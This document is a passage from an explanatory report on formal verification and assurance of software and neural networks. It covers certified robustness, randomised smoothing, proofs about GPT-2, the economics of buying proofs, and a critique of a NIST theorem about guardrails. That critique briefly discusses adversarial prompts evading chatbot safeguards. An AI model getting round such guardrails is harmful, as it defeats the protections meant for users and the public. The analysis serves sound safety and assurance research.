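Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques for verifying networks cannot rule out faults in the software that runs them. It provides 912 test problems for tools that analyse that code, including complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

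### Networks trained to be verifiable

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of six such networks and their certified robustness to small changes in every pixel of an image. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. Four of the networks appear below. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

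| Images and permitted change in brightness (out of 255) | Network | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Verifiable training lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points when each pixel may change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and by about 38 points when it may change by up to 8. Even an 8-step change is hard for a person to see.

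Widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy by almost two percentage points but lowered the share of images with a proof of robustness by almost six. The wider network isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. The verifier used about 400 hours of computing, or $1,000 at the assumed price, on those 1,433 images without reaching an answer.

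The two kinds of property also differ in how much they cover. The ACAS Xu proofs hold for whole regions of flight conditions, so the maker can finish them before the aircraft takes off. A robustness proof for a test photograph covers only small changes to that photograph. To give users the same guarantee for their own photographs, a service would have to run the verifier on each one.

### Randomised smoothing

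Randomised smoothing also certifies robustness one input at a time. The standard reference is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. It only requires running the network, not analysing its internals, so it can handle networks far too large for branch and bound.

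The guarantee works because a small shift in the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, and p the share of all possible noisy copies that receive the winning answer. If an attacker shifts the input by a distance r, that share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The answer cannot change while this bound is above one half, which holds for any r below σΦ⁻¹(p).

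Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample of n runs. If all n agree, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9 percent confidence. The table shows the resulting radius and the cost of one prediction if each run costs a hundredth of a cent.

| Runs, all in agreement | p is at least | Certified radius | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without smoothing | – | None | $0.0001 |
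| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50 noise widths | $0.01 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46 noise widths | $0.10 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20 noise widths | $1 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81 noise widths | $10 |

Going from 100 runs to 100,000 costs a thousand times as much but makes the radius only about two and a half times as large. Even that assumes the best case, in which every noisy copy receives the same answer. If 1 percent receive a different answer, the radius cannot exceed 2.33 noise widths, however many runs the service pays for.

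If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise width is 0.25, a radius of 3.81 noise widths is a distance of 0.95. When that distance is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, each number can change by about 4 steps out of 255. More noise would give a larger radius, but it would hide more of the image, so the network would make more mistakes.

The guarantee can also fail by chance. At 99.9 percent confidence, up to one prediction in a thousand may come with a radius that is too large. A service that made a million certified predictions a day could issue up to a thousand faulty certificates in that time.

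### Trading proof length for tightness

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a network's parameters carry out, could make proofs about the network shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a list, then tried to prove that each one is right on at least a stated share of all lists.

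The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 require 16.8 million runs, and each additional number multiplies that by 64. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the network works, for example that it gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, so checking that the network gives more weight to the larger number in each pair takes far less work than checking every list.

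The shorter proof establishes a weaker result. An explanation never accounts for a network's parameters perfectly, and the proof must allow for the largest error that the unexplained part could cause. Suppose the correct number's score is 0.8 higher than the next highest, and the explanation leaves an error of up to 0.1 in each of ten steps. The errors might mostly cancel in practice, but the proof must allow for a total of 1.0, so it cannot show that the network is right. Gross and colleagues found that better understanding led to more efficient proofs, and they identified the build-up of these unexplained errors as a key obstacle. They suggest that researchers might in future settle for heuristic guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst ones.

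They studied single-layer transformers without the ReLU-style layers that normally sit between attention layers, so the results are little evidence of the cost for a useful model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later uses of the approach, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound. That may be their main use for now, because it takes little compute to check a network this small by trying every input instead.

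### What researchers have proved about language models

The largest language models in this line of work are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the others. For example, it examines whether the word a head attends to most stays the same when the input changes slightly.

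One experiment used 60 sentences that repeat a name to test two heads that earlier research had described as detectors of repeated words. Under a very small change to the input, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 sentences and the other in only one. Inspection had already hinted at a difference, because the weaker head attended to the expected word in just 36 of the original sentences, but the proofs showed that the difference was much larger.

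A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and these proofs cover only tiny changes to those numbers, at most 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other word. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover replacing even one word, and a user who types text cannot make the changes it does cover. For a much smaller model, BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues also covered the region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what a user might do. There, the more stable of two heads provably kept its main target in 43 to 57 percent of cases.

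The evidence is weaker when the analysis covers more layers. The results for the first layer rest entirely on mathematical bounds. For several layers, or the whole model, the method estimates part of the error by sampling and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call these results sound too, and their searches found no counterexample. But a sampled estimate with a safety factor is not a proven bound, so the whole-model results fall short of formal assurance in the strict sense.

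The method took about 2,700 seconds per sample on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. At $2.50 an hour, each sample cost just under $2, and a thousand samples would take 750 hours. A search for counterexamples found none in 91 percent of cases, but the method certified only 41 percent, so about half of the statements that are probably true remained unproved. The largest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, about 2,800 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Even if the cost grew only in proportion to size, one sample would cost about $5,000.

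Some proofs about language tasks don't cover the language model. In the competition's sentence-classification questions, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A proof shows that the small classifier gives the right answer throughout a box that contains several rewordings of the same sentence. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Many points in a box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier would get a real sentence wrong.

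Another approach is to examine the model's replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so in principle a computer could list every reply and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10⁴⁷ replies of ten tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a systematic search through a system's possible behaviours, within limits that keep the search manageable. For example, following only the five most likely tokens at each step would leave about 10 million ten-token replies. The search would then establish only the total probability of the replies it left out, not what they contain.

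### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods cost much less because they treat the model as a black box. One of them, conformal prediction, uses past errors to bound future ones. Suppose a developer runs a model on 999 random cases, scores how wrong each answer is and takes the 950th-lowest score as a threshold. The next case from the same source will exceed the threshold with a probability of at most 5 percent, whatever the model's size or design. A medical chatbot could use this to list enough possible diagnoses that the right one is included at least 95 percent of the time. Two of the 2026 competition tools, NNV and n2v, include conformal methods. NNV's developers say these methods scale better to large networks but give only probabilistic guarantees.

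The 95 percent is an average over all cases. If 4 percent of the chatbot's users write in a language it handles badly, the list could be wrong for every one of them and the guarantee would still hold.

Random testing, as in the pump example, can also put a limit on a language model's failure rate. *Lumos* (2025) is a framework for certifying language-model systems this way. At one cent a reply, showing with 99.9 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 6,900 prompts and $69, plus the cost of judging the replies. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million prompts and $69,000, plus judging. The number of parameters affects the price only through the cost of a reply, and the developer can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

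For language models, these methods can give a buyer much of the assurance they would want about ordinary use, if the test prompts resemble real ones. But a model that fails on one random prompt in a million may fail every time on a prompt that an attacker has found, and the attacker can reuse or publish that prompt.

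## Which skills are scarce, and what can a correct proof still miss?

Now that AI writes most of the proofs, people mainly work on the specifications and models. For the drug pump, this takes someone who understands both logic and sedation, or two people who can explain their subjects to each other.

### From a dose limit to a specification

"No more than 15 milligrams an hour" could mean at least three things for a sedation pump. If the limit applies to each clock hour, the pump could deliver 15 milligrams at 1:59 and another 15 at 2:00 without breaking it. Applying the limit to any 60 consecutive minutes prevents that but still allows 15 milligrams in a single burst. Limiting the rate at every moment prevents the burst too, but forbids the quick first dose that a doctor may want when sedation begins. A clinician has to choose between these rules, and may not realise there is a choice until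 an engineer asks.

The engineer and the clinician also have to decide which properties matter, because a proof checker cannot detect that one has been left out. For example, the pump may need to stop when air enters the line, or clear the previous patient's settings before it starts.

Modelling the hardware takes measurement as well as logic. Suppose a worn motor can deliver up to 5 percent more than the software commands. To keep the true rate at or below 15, the software must never command more than about 14.28. No one can work out the 5 percent from the code, so someone has to test worn motors.

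AI can draft specifications and models, but people then have to review them. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds tools for AI agents to produce verified software. One of the guiding questions in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* is how people and AI can work together effectively to write and review specifications and models.

### A valid proof about nothing

The two lines below are in the proof language Lean. The first defines a pump that always delivers 150 milligrams an hour, and the second appears to prove that its dose never exceeds 15.

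```
def dose (reading : Nat) : Nat := 150
theorem dose_safe (r : Nat) (h : r < 0) : dose r ≤ 15 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero r)
```

The proof is valid. "Nat" means a whole number that is zero or greater, and the condition labelled h limits the theorem to readings below zero. No such readings exist, so the theorem is true but covers no cases. An engineer could make this mistake by typing "<" instead of ">". Lean's list of unproved assumptions would not show it, because the condition is part of the theorem.

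Two quick checks would catch this error. A reviewer could ask for an example of a reading that meets the condition, which nobody could supply. Or the reviewer could deliberately make the program worse, say by changing 150 to 1,500, and rerun the proof. If it still passes, the theorem doesn't restrict the dose. But neither check would reveal that the limit should have been 10 instead of 15, or that the specification lacks a rule about air in the line.

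A second reviewer helps most if they make different mistakes from the first. If each independently finds 80 percent of the errors, together they miss 4 percent. A second copy of the AI model that wrote the specification may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the first did, and so add little.

### How many people can do this work?

There are no reliable figures for the number of formal methods specialists or their pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them among software developers, whose median pay was about $133,000 in May 2024. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) surveyed 130 prominent experts for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* and warned that university courses on the subject were shrinking. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes verified systems in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* as still rare, expensive and mostly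 isolated from one another.

To estimate roughly how much expert time wider use could take, suppose a specialist needs one week to review the specification and assumptions for one program. If each specialist works 45 weeks a year, reviewing 10,000 programs would keep about 220 specialists busy for a year.

Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, expects automation and AI to ease the shortage of specialists. This is already happening in proof writing, but there is weaker evidence of it in choosing and reviewing specifications. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes an international fellowship to quickly train many computer scientists to protect critical infrastructure with AI-assisted formal methods. Trainees would need to spend time with the people who run that infrastructure, because they know which failures matter.

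### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs across several computers, which have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or machines fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some could crash a server or give users wrong results.

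None of the 16 bugs found were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, the network and the disk. The other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not require the system to carry out each request only once. One of the tools could report success when the program searching for the proof had crashed.

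These results are good evidence that the proofs worked, since the protocols are the hardest part of such systems to get right. They also suggest that a buyer should spend money on ordinary testing at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. All three were research systems, so the proportions may differ in commercial products.

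Tools that verify neural networks have similar problems. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed questions whose answers they already knew, and found several numerical tolerance problems and a programming bug in widely used verifiers.

Proofs about Wi-Fi security were correct but missed an attack. Researchers had proved that the procedure by which a device joins a protected network keeps the encryption key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) then showed that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The proofs had not covered when a device should install its key.

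Models of hardware can also leave out behavior that attackers use. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, exploit the way processors predict which instructions will come next. Wrong predictions leave traces in the processor's cache, and an attacker can recover secrets by measuring how long memory takes to respond. A proof that relies on a processor model without caches or timing cannot rule out such attacks.

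*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists what users of verified software still have to trust: the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical environment. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a similar point and compares formal methods to a slice of Swiss cheese. In this image from safety engineering, each slice is an imperfect defence, and the holes in the stacked slices rarely line up.

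### Systems that nobody has specified

Mike Dodds, also of Galois, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most systems have no specification. He distinguishes difficult problems from merely expensive ones. AI has made proofs much less expensive to write, but a missing specification is a difficult problem.

The software that schedules a hospital's operating rooms, for example, may have grown out of twenty years of requests from surgeons, nurses and managers, and its code may be the only complete description of what it does. An AI model could turn that code into a specification, but every existing bug would then become a requirement. To do better, the hospital would have to settle questions that its staff have never agreed on, such as who gets the room when two urgent patients arrive together. Sometimes reasonable requirements contradict one another, as the competing definitions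 of fairness do.

Newly designed systems have this problem too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build software that runs language models for many customers, with machine-checked guarantees. One concern is a failure to isolate customers whose queries share a graphics chip. Almost no shared service could satisfy the obvious specification, that one customer's queries never affect what another customer observes, because replies slow down when other customers are busy. The text of a reply can also change, since chips may round numbers differently when they process queries in larger batches. The specification therefore has to permit some influence, and an attacker may find a way to exploit it.

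The call for proposals through which ARIA funds Keystone says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs but not of an AI-written specification, which a person has to check against what the users want.

Dodds's argument is strongest against trying to prove that a whole system does what it should. Proving many useful properties requires much less. For example, the Anthropic project described earlier could prove that libraries never make certain memory errors without fully describing what each library is meant to do. *AI Security Priorities* ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda, and expects it to secure substantial portions of vulnerable components but not to eliminate all risks.

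### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Some advocates want proofs about how an AI system will affect people and the physical world, as in the "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs are mostly out of reach. Dickson says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need more accurate models and starting data than anyone could realistically obtain. People and institutions are even harder to model, because they change their behaviour in response to the system.

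Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal, disagrees with *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* about how well we know the laws of physics. His reply cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics underlies the everyday world. On this view, we already have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws that matter in daily life.

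That answers the claim that the rules are missing, but the rules can still be impractical to calculate with. Writing down the general quantum state of 300 particles, each with two possible states, takes about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A single protein can contain thousands of atoms. Scientists therefore use approximations, and a proof that relied on one would need a guaranteed limit on the approximation's error. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that proposals that depend on modelling biology this well require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

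A proof can allow for a range of possibilities, so it doesn't always need an accurate model. Suppose patients clear a sedative from 10 to 40 litres of blood an hour. In a simple model, the concentration in the blood settles at the dose rate divided by this clearance. If the safe maximum is 0.3 milligrams per litre, the dose can't exceed 3 milligrams an hour without putting the slowest patients above it. At that dose, the fastest patients would settle at only 0.075, so some may stay awake. Measuring each patient's clearance would allow better doses, but the proof would then also assume that the measurement is right.

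Omohundro also responds to critics who cite the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a related limit in its title. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. Omohundro answers that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. This is convincing for new software, where a developer can rewrite a safe program that fails the check. It helps less with older software, and engineers can't redesign a patient's body to make it verifiable.

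In a separate comment, Omohundro recommends designing systems so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified safety criteria, for example by obtaining cryptographic keys. This is a realistic aim for cryptography and access control, where engineers can describe in detail what an attacker can do. Omohundro also wants to protect social mechanisms against manipulation, but nobody has a comparable description of all the ways to manipulate people.

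### What the NIST theorem proves

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that, according to NIST, shows no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

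Vassilev's preprint proves that for any checker there is a true statement it can never confirm. The statement has the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. This sets a limit on how far the prompt can be compressed. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a typical random string of a million letters has no program much shorter than itself.

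An example with n equal to a million bits shows why the checker fails. A program could search through blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker confirms that some prompt can only be printed by a program longer than a million bits, then print that prompt. This search program, including the checker, might be only 100,000 bits long. If it ever printed a prompt, it would be a short program for that prompt, so the checker would have confirmed something false. A reliable checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any blocked prompt. But the statement is true for infinitely many of them, because there are infinitely many blocked prompts and only a finite number of programs up to a million bits long.

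Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. A guardrail has to recognise forbidden requests, but it doesn't have to calculate how far they can be compressed. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the proof. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is useless, but it is finite and impossible to evade. The pump's output checker is also finite, but it is useful, and its dose limit holds for every possible network output. Vassilev's second theorem, for systems that limit prompt length, uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

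Even so, experience supports NIST's practical advice. Attackers keep finding new ways round chatbots' safeguards, and ordinary language offers endless ways to disguise a request. NIST recommends that organisations constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

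A buyer can pay once for a proof that fixed code keeps a dose below 15, and the proof will not weaken as attackers become more skilled. The buyer must still ensure that the code stays the same and the assumptions remain true. Spectre showed that even assumptions about hardware can fail. There is no comparable specification for a promise that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon. A company that sells such a promise can offer only evidence from the attacks it has tried, and someone has to keep paying for new tests and updates while the chatbot is in use.

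## When is a proof worth its cost?

The maker of the drug pump already tests its software, and would keep testing parts of it even after buying a proof. The maker should therefore weigh the price of a proof against what the proof adds to testing, which is much less than all the harm a faulty pump could do. The proof is worth buying if

p × L × r × T + S > C

Here p is the chance each year that a serious fault gets past testing and does harm, L is the resulting loss, and r is the share of that risk the proof removes. T is the number of years the product stays in use, and S is what the proof saves on testing and repairs. C is the total over those years of the six costs described earlier, from writing the specification to repeating the work after each change. L includes losses to patients and hospitals as well as to the maker, though a maker that doesn't have to pay for other people's losses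 may leave them out.

### Two prices for the pump's proof

Suppose the proof covers the software that reads the sensors, applies the dose limit and drives the motor. Suppose also that, after testing, there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that costs $200 million in injuries, lawsuits and recalled pumps. The expected loss is then $200,000 a year. The proof can't remove all of that, because the specification may be wrong or a motor may wear faster than modeled. If it removes 80 percent, it saves $160,000 a year, or $1.6 million over ten years.

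Writing the proof by hand might cost $1.2 million, enough to cover about 3,300 lines of code at seL4's price per line. Ten years of upkeep at $60,000 a year would bring the total to $1.8 million, which is $200,000 more than the proof would save the maker. If AI lowers the initial price to $300,000, with the same upkeep, the total falls to $900,000 and the maker comes out $700,000 ahead. Discounting future costs and savings by 5 percent a year widens the hand-written proof's shortfall to about $430,000 and cuts the cheaper proof's gain to about $470,000.

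Savings on testing could also change the result. If the proof made $30,000 of tests unnecessary each year, it would save another $300,000 over ten years, and even the hand-written proof would be worth buying, though barely.

The answer depends heavily on p, as the table shows.

| Yearly chance of the fault | Loss prevented over ten years | Net gain from the $1.8 million proof | Net gain from the $0.9 million proof |
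|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $16 million | $14.2 million | $15.1 million |
| 1 in 500 | $3.2 million | $1.4 million | $2.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.6 million | –$0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $0.8 million | –$1.0 million | –$0.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.16 million | –$1.64 million | –$0.74 million |

The more expensive proof breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 890, and the cheaper one at about 1 in 1,780. The fall in price therefore changes the decision only if the true chance is between those two figures. That range is narrow because upkeep makes up two thirds of the cheaper proof's cost. If upkeep also fell, to $6,000 a year, the cheaper proof would break even at about 1 in 4,400.

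A proof that passes the test today may still be worth delaying while prices are falling. At a yearly chance of 1 in 500, buying the $1.8 million proof now gains $1.4 million over the ten years. Waiting two years to buy it gains about $1.8 million, because the $900,000 saved on the proof outweighs two years of extra risk. The patients treated in those two years would bear much of that risk.

### Why tests cannot supply the probability

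A maker rarely knows p to within a factor of ten. If 10,000 pumps are in constant use and one overdose caused by software is enough to trigger the $200 million loss, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means one such overdose in ten million pump-years. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the maker would need about 30 million pump-years without such an overdose, which would take the whole fleet 3,000 years.

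If a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures an hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(–λT). To give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, a test without failures must be long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5 percent chance of passing it, which makes T about 3/λ. Showing with that confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

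Aircraft engineers do need failure rates that low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also show that a clean record is weak evidence of reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000.

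In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

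Finding and fixing bugs during testing helps less and less, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

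Some engineers have tried to get around these limits by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. To confirm that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would need to do about as much testing as they would for a single program.

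Testing is more practical for systems that make decisions slowly, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge. A controller that decides once a minute makes only 600 decisions in ten hours. Testing it to their target would still take 1,900 years at ten simulated decisions a second, but only about a week at the million a second assumed earlier for the pump. Computing power is then no longer the obstacle, but the simulated readings must still resemble those on real wards, and something must check whether each answer is right, which is easy for a dose limit but hard for a diagnosis.

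A maker's track record can't fill the gap either. If a maker's last n products all succeeded and it has no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault each year is about 1 percent over ten years. To support that figure from its record alone, the maker would need 98 earlier pumps that had each gone ten years without such a fault.

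The share of risk that a proof removes is uncertain too. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a proof is wrong, the true failure rate remains unknown and could be high or low. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong. For the pump, the cheaper proof breaks even if it removes 45 percent of the risk, and the more expensive one if it removes 90 percent. A maker who doubts its own estimates can still check whether the evidence supports a figure above these thresholds.

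### The 37 percent limit

Economists have a well-known model for a similar decision. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. If an attack succeeds with probability v and the potential loss is L, the expected loss is vL. (Their L already allows for the chance that anyone attacks.) Spending z lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), so the net benefit is

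[v – S(z, v)] × L – z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, this optimal spending is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

An example from one of these families shows why the limit is so low. Suppose the expected loss is $2 million, and the first $500,000 of spending halves the risk, preventing $1 million of loss. The next $500,000 lowers the risk only from a half to a third of its original level, which prevents another $333,000 of loss, less than it costs. The best amount to spend is $500,000, or 25 percent of the expected loss.

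The pump's expected loss over ten years is also $2 million, so the 37 percent limit would be about $736,000. That would rule out the $0.9 million proof, which the decision rule recommends. The two rules give different answers because Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar buys a little more safety, with no fixed costs. But half a proof of the dose limit may guarantee nothing, so the maker is choosing between spending nothing and spending $0.9 million to prevent $1.6 million of expected loss.

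In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found curves for which the best amount to spend approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, it can be nearly 100 percent. In the extreme case, each dollar reduces the risk almost as much as the one before until the risk is gone. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the 37 percent limit to many other curves, but that it doesn't always hold.

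When an attacker needs only one security hole, each proof can remove more risk than the last. If a program has three entry points, each with an independent 30 percent chance of containing a hole, the chance of a break-in is 66 percent. Proving the first entry point secure lowers it to 51 percent, proving the second lowers it to 30 percent, and proving the third lowers it to zero. The first proof removes 15 percentage points of risk and the third removes 30, so a company that stops after one, expecting diminishing returns, would be making a mistake.

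In the original model, the threat also stays the same whatever the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the defender's best level of spending may be as high as the entire potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that arrive in bursts.

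Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model also leaves out catastrophic losses and investments that protect several sets of information at once, and that there is no simple way to find the probabilities it needs. The 37 percent figure therefore suits a general security budget, for staff training or monitoring, better than the purchase of a single proof.

### Intel's division fault

In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave slightly wrong answers when dividing. Intel (1994) said the fault affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers and considered it an extremely minor technical problem. At first, the company replaced chips only for people it judged to need a new one. After weeks of criticism, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked.

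Even then, nobody knew how large the loss would be. A company official expected at least $30 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Intel Offers to Replace Chip*, while the Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* reported analysts' estimates of $150 million to $800 million. Intel's *1994* annual report puts the charge at $475 million before tax. Most of that loss came from replacing hardware and from customers' loss of confidence, so an engineer who had counted only the harm from wrong answers would have greatly underestimated L.

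A $5 million proof of the division circuit that removed 80 percent of the risk would have been worth buying if the chance of such a loss was more than about 1 in 76. Intel's later choices suggest that the case for paying doesn't rest only on hindsight. It soon began a large effort to verify the arithmetic in its next major design, the Pentium Pro, and most of its processors over the following decade contained formally verified parts.

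Intel's engineers later tried using proofs in place of most testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes their work on the part of the chip that carries out calculations, which implements more than 2,700 basic operations. The engineers did some early testing but dropped the long final stage, in which testers try to cover every interesting case. The proofs took about 20 person-years, and the team was about as large as a typical testing team, or perhaps slightly larger.

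Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any major part of the design. One got through because a specification was incomplete, and another was in logic that the team hadn't yet verified. In the third, the circuit followed its protocol, but the protocol produced the wrong result.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proofs often look like a poor investment. If a company first tests a design thoroughly, few bugs remain for a proof to find, so p in the decision rule is small. The company has also already paid for the tests, so S is zero. Replacing the tests with proofs made S large, so the proofs could compete on cost. The engineers expected later projects to be easier because they could reuse much of the work.

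Chips are a favourable case for proof partly because testing them before manufacture is slow. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, against 2.66 billion for the finished chip. Faults can also be very expensive to repair after manufacture, though they aren't always. When Intel confirmed a flaw in its newest processors in 1997, it said that software upgrades could fix it and that it didn't expect to replace any chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997).

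### Amazon's faster designs

Amazon's engineers have reported benefits beyond avoiding losses. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, quote their account of a bug in DynamoDB, a cloud database, that had passed design reviews, code reviews and testing. The engineers also said formal methods find design bugs that no other technique they know of can find.

Bernardi and colleagues quote another account in which the ability to check an optimisation formally let cautious engineers make bolder design choices without adding risk. Airbus similarly improved the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 percent by using CompCert, the verified C compiler. The pump example counted lost performance as a cost of proof, but performance improved in these cases, so the performance item in the total cost, C, would be negative.

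These accounts are some evidence that formal methods can pay for themselves at a company whose services support many other businesses. But they come from engineers who chose to use the methods, and they don't include the cost of the work or the losses it prevented. The bugs they describe were in designs, and checking a design doesn't show that the finished code follows it.

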